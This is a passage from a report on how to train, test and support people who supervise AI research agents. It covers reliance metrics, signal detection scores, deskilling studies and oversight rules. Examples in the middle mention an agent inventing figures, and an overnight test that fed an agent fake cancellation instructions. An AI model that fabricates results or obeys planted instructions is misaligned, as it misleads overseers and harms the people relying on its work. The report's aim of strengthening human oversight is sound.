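| Knowledge and use | What AI systems are and how to use them | A short test with right answers, such as the 12-question AICOS-S |
| Epistemic oversight | Checking the sources and evidence behind an output | A questionnaire on critical thinking, plus a short verification task |
| Reliance calibration | How people divide mental work between themselves and the AI | A questionnaire about reliance, straight after a realistic task |
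| Operational control | Permissions, changes of plan, recovery and proof that work is finished | A realistic task from the person's own job |

Among the 24 publications in the review, Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers all the skills in the last row, though some measures cover some of them. The search was targeted and may have missed tests, and Verí alone judged what each instrument covers. Nobody has tried the four tests as a set, so an organisation that adopted them would have to work out its own pass marks.

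The third test also relies on people's accounts of their own behaviour, but an instructor with a set of agent outputs can observe that behaviour directly.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

The simplest measures are the share of bad outputs that a trainee accepts (over-reliance) and the share of good outputs that they reject (under-reliance). Researchers often report only one of them. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

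Even the two rates together can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because a trainee who accepts a wrong exclusion rule may already have believed it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) deal with this by having people answer once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer. They count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

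Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept their own right answer ÷ times the person was right and the AI was wrong

A perfect judge would score 100% on both relative AI reliance (how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice) and relative self-reliance (how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong). Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who were trying to spot fake hotel reviews, with advice that was right half the time. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. People therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their answers whatever the advice. The researchers instead took the 71.9%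 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which suggests slightly better judgement.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, in over 41,000 human decisions from 10 datasets on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, and in about 13, the AI was wrong and the person had been right. People therefore blocked about 10 of the AI's errors but refused about 14 of its right answers, so on average they would have done slightly better by always following it.

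Asking trainees for their own answer first changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that it may make people more careful, or more attached to their first answer. It is also impractical when the analysis takes a day to do by hand. In that case, the instructor could ask only for the decision that matters, such as which pupils to exclude.

Another option is to withhold advice at random. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians received AI advice on all but one randomly selected case, so the researchers could compare decisions made with and without advice. This comparison shows how advice changes a group's decisions, but not what a particular clinician would have done on a particular case.

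### Separating judgement from suspicion

For finished work that trainees accept or reject, signal detection theory combines the two rates in a more useful way. Let H be the share of bad outputs that the trainee rejects, and F the share of good outputs that they reject. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A half becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the trainee, that bad outputs look more suspicious on average, and that the trainee rejects anything above some threshold. The distance in suspiciousness between the average bad output and the average good one is d′. A trainee who rejects good and bad outputs at the same rate scores 0, whatever that rate is.

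The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A high c means that the trainee needs a strong reason before rejecting something.

Suppose an instructor tests trainees on 20 bad outputs and 80 good ones. Before training, a typical trainee rejects 6 of the bad outputs and 4 of the good ones. Some trainees then take course A and others take course B.

| | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Total mistakes | d′ | c |
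|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 of 20 (H = .30) | 4 of 80 (F = .05) | 18 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| After course A | 14 of 20 (H = .70) | 24 of 80 (F = .30) | 30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After course B | 14 of 20 (H = .70) | 4 of 80 (F = .05) | 10 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

Both courses more than double the number of errors trainees catch, but course A only makes them warier, while course B nearly doubles d′. The criterion c falls after both courses, so a lower c doesn't mean a course has failed.

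The share of correct decisions is a less reliable guide because it depends on the mix of outputs. With 20 bad and 80 good outputs, course A appears to do harm, since accuracy falls from 82% to 70%. If the trainees behaved the same way on 50 bad and 50 good outputs, their accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 70%, and course A would look like a success. d′ would be the same in both cases. Because people's thresholds also shift with the share of errors, the instructor should keep the mix the same before and after training.

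Published measures of "appropriate reliance" can have this problem too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice was not detectably different for correct and incorrect advice. A score like this rises whenever people accept more advice from a system that is usually right.

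Accuracy can also stay the same while the amount of evidence people require changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. People with more relevant knowledge had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on how much evidence they needed.

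Studies define a hit differently, which affects whether their d′ and c values can be compared. Benk and Miller's d′ measures skill at finding themes, not at finding the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit, whereas the example above counts rejecting bad work. This difference leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c. Under Berger and colleagues' definition, the rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43.

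### How many outputs a reliable score needs

Small tests produce erratic scores. The inspection exercise in the one-day module has four flawed analyses and ten sound ones. A trainee who judges them all correctly has H = 1 and F = 0, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so H becomes 4.5 ÷ 5, F becomes 0.5 ÷ 11, and d′ is 2.97. A trainee who misses one error and rejects one sound analysis gets 1.62, so two wrong decisions cut the score almost in half.

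A hundred outputs are better, but still not enough to be confident about one person. In the example above, a standard approximation gives each d′ for course B a 95% margin of error of about 0.74. The gain of 1.05 has a margin of about 1.05, so its 95% interval extends down to about zero, and chance could only just explain it. At six minutes per output, the trainee would need ten hours to take the test once.

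A course is easier to evaluate than a single trainee. If 12 trainees each took the test before and after course B and improved by similar amounts, the margin of error on their average gain would be about 0.3. Because people may improve just by taking the test twice, the instructor should randomly assign some people to take the course later and test them at the same times as the others. Splitting the outputs into two sets, with half the group starting on each set and then switching, prevents trainees from reusing answers they remember.

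These margins cover only the luck involved in individual decisions. People also vary from task to task. A researcher who is excellent at checking regressions may be poor at checking literature searches. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point to older research on practical tests which found that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get. If one task has reliability ρ, then k similar tasks have reliability:

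kρ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If one task has a reliability of 0.2, four tasks reach only 0.5, and it takes 16 to reach 0.8. An instructor who can run only four tasks can use the scores to decide what each trainee should practise next, but shouldn't rely on them to decide who may work unsupervised.

### What the finished work doesn't show

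Two trainees could hand in the same correct regression table after supervising the agent very differently. One might have caught the agent inventing figures and restored an earlier version, while the other gave it access to every file in the laboratory and was lucky. The instructor therefore has to score the record of how each trainee supervised the agent, as well as the table.

Average delay can be a misleading measure of timeliness because it leaves out trainees who never intervene. If three trainees out of 12 stop a faulty run after two minutes and the other nine never stop it, the average delay is still two minutes. It is better to set a deadline, such as the moment before the agent first uses the invented figures. H is then the share of faulty runs that a trainee stops between the first sign of trouble and the deadline, and F is the share of sound runs that they stop. The instructor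 can calculate d′ from these as before.

For permissions, the instructor can list the access that the task requires, then count the extra permissions the trainee granted and the required ones they withheld. Waiting to see whether the agent does damage is a poor test, because it may do none even if the trainee was careless. Peh and colleagues ran an agent overnight on a scripted stream of messages that included demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent made no refunds and no wrong cancellations, even when its instructions were a single line.

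To test recovery, Verí suggests giving trainees a known-good version of the work and an agent that has since made a wrong assumption. They have to decide whether to repair the work, rewind, restart or escalate. The instructor can compare their final files with a clean copy and check whether they reported anything irreversible, such as a sent email.

Trainees can also be scored on how much they delegate. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which people sort puzzle pieces alongside a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of them in time. Players can change the robot's share at any moment, so the researchers can compare that share with what the robot can manage. The paper reports no results. The measure suits work that people can divide freely. It would be misleading for whole tasks, because if an agent gets 80% of regressions right, the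 best choice might be to delegate all of them or none, depending on how serious an error would be.

Finally, trainees should understand what they hand in. For some questions, the test that Peh and colleagues are developing locks the person's work, switches off the AI and asks what the work says or does. An accurate description earns credit even if the work itself is wrong, since the examiner has already marked that fault. Such questions would have identified the two designers in the employee-turnover task who produced complete notebooks but couldn't explain their models.

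Adding these scores could let a trainee make up for leaking pupils' names with a high mark for knowledge. Verí suggests minimum requirements in each area, with automatic failure for some safety or integrity breaches. Peh and colleagues cap a question's result after a serious failure. When they tried their rules on simulated candidates, one careless slip meant failing the whole test if each area had only one question. With two questions per area, the slip averaged out, but leaking private information still meant failing that area. Neither proposal has yet been shown to lead to better decisions about real people.

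### Decisions with no right answer

The instructor can't calculate H and F when both options are reasonable, and marking the final report as right or wrong doesn't solve this. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that analysed the same data under different assigned personas and often reached opposing conclusions. Even so, 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review of the methods, and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), separate runs on the same data frequently gave different answers on whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

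What the instructor can measure is deference, by randomly assigning the option that the agent argues for, as in the farming trial:

Deference = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing option A when the agent favours B

Suppose that before a course, 85% of trainees weight farms equally when the agent recommends it, and 25% do so when the agent recommends the alternative. Deference is the difference, 60 points. If the figures after the course are 70% and 45%, deference has fallen to 25 points.

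The agent may have a good argument, so zero is not necessarily ideal. The instructor should therefore also record whether trainees tell the reader that another choice was reasonable, and whether they report the result of that choice.

Measuring deference requires a lot of data. With the 36 decisions from the one-day module, the margin of error can be as large as 33 points either way. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 400 decisions, even if every decision is independent. A single class can use the exercise for discussion, but an evaluation would need to combine results from many classes.

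### Work samples with a live agent

The most realistic test is a work sample, in which people do a piece of the job with the agent they would normally use. The difficulty is that the agent may do so well that everyone passes. Peh and colleagues call the chance of passing with no skill the question's "AI floor". If c is now this floor, and S is the chance that a person has the skill the question requires, their chance of passing is:

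c + (1 − c)S

With a floor of 50%, someone who has a 40% chance of managing the human part will pass 70% of the time. For people whose skill matches a question's difficulty, a test with a floor of c needs (1 + c) ÷ (1 − c) times as many questions to be as precise as a test with no floor. That is 1.5 times as many with a floor of 20%, and three times as many with a floor of 50%.

Before anyone takes the test, its designers can estimate the floor, meaning the score that lazy strategies can earn, by trying those strategies on the agent. Peh and colleagues did this about 700 times while designing their questions. Many familiar ways of making a task hard had no effect. The model detected conflicting figures in all 10 runs that contained them, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs where it had both a draft and its source. On ten of the 16 main questions, someone who simply pasted in the task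 and sent back the answer could fail. Only three of those ten withstood lazy strategies such as pasting the task in pieces or relaying each new message in every condition.

For a test of supervision, the lazy strategies would include accepting everything, stopping every run and asking the agent to check its own work. If the agent's check finds the error, the instructor can give the trainee credit, since a sensible person would do the same at work, but should recognise that the result came mostly from the agent. The questions that held up best required something else, such as responding to information that arrived partway through or explaining the work with the AI switched off.

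Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing this test commercially, and all their evidence comes from simulations with one model. Real candidates may find other shortcuts or fail tasks they could have done.

### When a score expires

A score from a live test applies to one version of the agent, because an update can make the same question easier or harder. Even small changes can matter. In one of Peh and colleagues' questions, the model usually made a mistake that a careful person would remove. Adding six facts irrelevant to the person's task cut the rate from nine runs in ten to four in ten. The researchers therefore treat a change of model as a new version of the test and recheck every question.

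Rechecking uses the same arithmetic as sampling an agent's work, so it takes 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that a lazy strategy succeeds less than 10% of the time. Peh and colleagues currently screen each question with five runs. This catches questions the AI can easily do alone, but even five failures out of five are consistent with a success rate as high as 45%.

Recorded outputs avoid this problem, since the planted errors stay the same after an update. An instructor can use one recorded set for years to compare classes, as long as the answers don't leak. But the recordings gradually stop resembling what trainees see at work.

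A record of the score should therefore include the date, the agent's version, the kinds of error in the test and the raw counts, such as "caught 14 of 20 flawed regressions and rejected 4 of 80 sound ones." Those counts will still mean something after the agent's next update, whereas a certificate that says "proficient" may not.

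## Keeping the skill, and what an organisation has to provide

A trainee's score can also go out of date because the trainee changes. Someone who hands most of their analysis to an agent gets less practice, and may gradually become worse at recognising bad analysis. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, lists the deskilling of researchers and the loss of entry-level research jobs among the risks. The two are related, since many people learn what a sound analysis looks like through junior work.

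### Learning less in the first place

The clearest evidence concerns people learning something new. In a randomised trial, Anthropic asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to write two features with a Python library they didn't know. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, and the rest worked without one. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the ability a supervisor needs most. The AI users finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

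The developers who worked without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suspects that fixing those errors taught them to debug. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four developers who left all the code to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask good questions may learn more with any tool.

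Nobody in this trial lost a skill they already had. The task lasted 35 minutes, the quiz came straight afterwards, and the assistant answered requests instead of carrying out a whole job. An agent would probably leave a learner with even less practice, but the trial didn't test one.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises longer experiments, which had mixed results. In high-school mathematics, ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without that loss. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them scored either very well or very badly. During outages of their AI assistant, call-centre workers still handled chats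 faster than they had before they got it.

Yao also followed 10,419 people who practise on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and looked for signs of AI use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation increase in those signs. Among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Yao suggests that these users use AI to support their practice, while many others use it to avoid practising. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, so other explanations are possible.

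### Losing a skill you had

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

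A fall of six points could matter a great deal to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The clinics went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended a screening programme and they took more people from their waiting lists. Detection was also lower than before on days when the AI was on, at 25.3%. AI may have weakened the doctors' own searching and only partly made up for it, or busier clinics or different patients may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything.

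A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
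|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The evidence is weaker for the less experienced doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group also had more than a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

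Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI may therefore make people search less carefully while it is part of their routine, without destroying the skill. That would be only partly reassuring for someone who supervises agents, because they will keep using them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, even found that trainees who first learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

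Research on pilots suggests that thinking skills are more at risk than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, and only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Nearly all of them could still work the older radio equipment, but they made serious mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what came next.

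Instrument failures gave a similar result. When an altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five then strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Noticing a problem and working out what to do about it are different abilities. A researcher who thinks "that number looks low" still has to find the 212 missing pupils.

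Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they can't show that automation caused these weaknesses. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that people keep a skill by closely following what the automation does. But pilots who were already weaker might also be more prone to mind-wandering.

Manual skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This is compatible with the simulator study because that study counted only fairly large errors.

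These studies suggest that people who let AI do the work often learn less, and that skilled people may become less attentive or less practised. The risk is probably greatest for the reasoning that supervisors rely on. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further and sum up the danger as "oversight degrades the overseer". The studies don't justify a claim that strong, because most of them examined people using AI or automation to do a task, not people supervising an agent, and the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results.

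### Staying in practice

Aviation deals with this by building practice into ordinary work. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance to airlines from the US aviation regulator, holds each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually. It also recommends that an airline's policy identify suitable times to fly by hand on normal flights. The guidance isn't binding, but airlines that follow it plan for practice instead of leaving it up to each pilot.

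A research group could likewise choose some jobs for people to do without an agent. The pilot studies suggest practising judgement more than typing. Forgetting the command for merging two files matters little compared with losing the ability to decide which pupils to exclude, predict roughly what a regression should show, or trace a strange result back to its cause. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its trial, expecting that remembering syntax will become less important than understanding a program's design.

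Nobody has established how often supervisors of agents need to practise. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots' thinking skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, while their well-learned hand skills had mostly survived. One complete analysis a month, from the raw file to the written result, would therefore be a cautious starting point. If each analysis takes six hours, that is about 4% of a 150-hour working month. The researcher can then run the agent on the same data and compare the results, which also provides fresh evidence about the agent.

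Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend regular unaided work, along with rotation, in which people move between tasks or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task. The Polish study is a reason not to rely on rotation alone. Its doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the clinics introduced it, so if AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice may help more when people find out afterwards what they missed, as they did in the training experiments that worked.

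Refreshers may not help much if they cover only familiar failures. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings coped with the failures no better than those who didn't. They suggest the practice may have covered only a few familiar failures. A group that repeats the same seeded error every year will probably have the same problem.

People at the start of their careers need a different arrangement, because they can't maintain a skill they haven't yet acquired. A new researcher could reasonably do the first few analyses of each kind by hand, use AI for explanations, and delegate only after they can find faults in someone else's work.

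A group shouldn't expect to detect a decline in skill from its own data. The Polish researchers needed 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of six points, and the estimate still ranged from 1.6 to 10.5. Twelve people who each do one unaided analysis a month will produce only 144 a year. Keeping up the practice makes more sense than waiting for proof that someone has got worse.

### Whether training burdens the wrong people

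All of this gives the supervisor more to do, though someone else may be better placed to prevent a failure. Passi and Singh argue that companies and regulators treat users as the safety mechanism for agents without giving users what they need to do that job. They quote OpenAI, which told users "you're always in control" in its launch announcement for ChatGPT's agent mode.

Passi and Singh warn that such users become "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and these users absorb the blame for failures that other people's decisions helped to cause. For example, a researcher who signs off on a false result may be blamed for it, even though the developer chose what the agent's log shows and a manager chose how many analyses to run and how long to allow for checking.

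Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that users are trying to get their own work done while supervising the agent that does it. They recommend that a different person approve important work, because someone who benefits from a result has a reason not to question it. They also want employers to drop targets that reward volume, because these make a researcher who checks carefully look less productive than one who clicks "approve".

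If a group produces 40 agent analyses a week and a proper check takes 90 minutes, checking them all properly takes 60 hours. If the group allows only 20 hours, its reviewer can check 13 analyses properly or spend half an hour on each of the 40. A course might help the reviewer use those 20 hours better, but it won't provide the other 40 hours needed to check every analysis properly.

Training can't supply authority either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need to intervene: permission to act, relevant expertise, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination when several people share the job. A course can teach expertise and improve understanding. But a junior researcher who would have to defy the head of the laboratory to stop a run lacks permission, however well they learned to spot trouble.

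Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly accept the opposing view that better tools will solve the problem, and several of their proposals are tools, such as interfaces that group related actions for review. But they argue that heavy use of AI may weaken the thinking people need to make use of an explanation. No interface can make up for hours of continuous approvals or for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. The same argument supports training, because people need skill to understand even an excellent record.

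Experiments described earlier support both sides. Reviewers who had a project's full record and an AI to search it found far more planted errors than reviewers without them, and the difference did not come from training. But a few students in the life-support simulation looked at every reading they needed and still accepted a false diagnosis.

Anthropic's test of approval prompts doesn't fit neatly on either side. Most testers approved a plainly dangerous command that they could see and had the power to refuse, so they probably didn't lack knowledge. The more likely problem was the number of harmless prompts around it, which depends on how the work is designed.

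The claim about blame has less evidence than the claim about working conditions. Passi and Singh rely on argument and on fieldwork in one laboratory, and did not count who took the blame when agents failed. Passi also co-wrote the other paper, so the two are not independent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks or conceptual argument. Little is known yet about how institutions treat a researcher whose agent made a mistake.

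Responsibility also depends on who made the choices. A professor who picks the agent, sets the deadline and signs the paper can't reasonably object to being held responsible. An assistant who made none of those decisions has a much stronger objection.

An organisation can use a fairly simple test to find out whether its reviewers miss errors because they lack training or because of their working conditions. It can give them an analysis in which it has planted an error, along with the complete trace and as much time as they want. If they find the error in the test but miss similar ones in normal work, they need more time or better records. If they miss it in the test too, they need training, or someone who knows the method better should do the checking.

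Oversight costs money, which gives employers a reason to neglect these conditions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this cost can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. It also warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for some agents, particularly those whose actions are irreversible. In those cases, even a trained supervisor with a generous employer cannot rely on stepping in later, which is another reason to withhold access.

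### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act deals with training and oversight in separate articles. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but it did not mandate minimum hours or a test. A general course might have satisfied it without giving anyone practice at catching an agent's mistakes.

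Article 14 concerns human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that probably excludes most ordinary research analysis. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and intervene in or override what the system does. Training can help with the first three. Whether overseers can intervene or override the system depends on how the developer built it and whether the employer lets people use the controls. In the 2024 text, Article 26 required organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

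The EU amended the Act in 2026, so organisations should take the exact duties and their starting dates from the current official text rather than from guides to the original.

Singapore's voluntary governance framework for agentic AI treats training users as part of an organisation's responsibility. ISO/IEC 42105 provides international guidance on human oversight of AI systems, but does not by itself oblige employers to train anyone.

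Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi complain that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The FAA comes closer to addressing this, because it asks airlines to find occasions for practice as well as asking pilots to be capable. A research group can hold itself to the same standard, whatever the law requires.

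### What to provide

- **Time to check.** Count the hours that proper checking would take and put them in people's workloads. If there aren't enough, run fewer analyses or decide openly which ones will go unchecked. Include the hours for unaided practice.
- **Authority to stop.** Name the people who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or refuse to sign. Nobody should suffer for stopping a run that turns out to be sound, if they had a reasonable cause.
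- **Readable traces.** Before adopting an agent, make sure that it keeps a record, that the group can see it, and that the supplier will hand over relevant logs after a failure. A reviewer should be able to get from a number in the report to the step that produced it.
- **A record of errors.** Agree in advance what counts as an error, and include wrong methods that happened to give the right answer. Record who caught each one and how, and use the cases in refreshers. Keep the record out of performance reviews, or people will stop reporting their mistakes.
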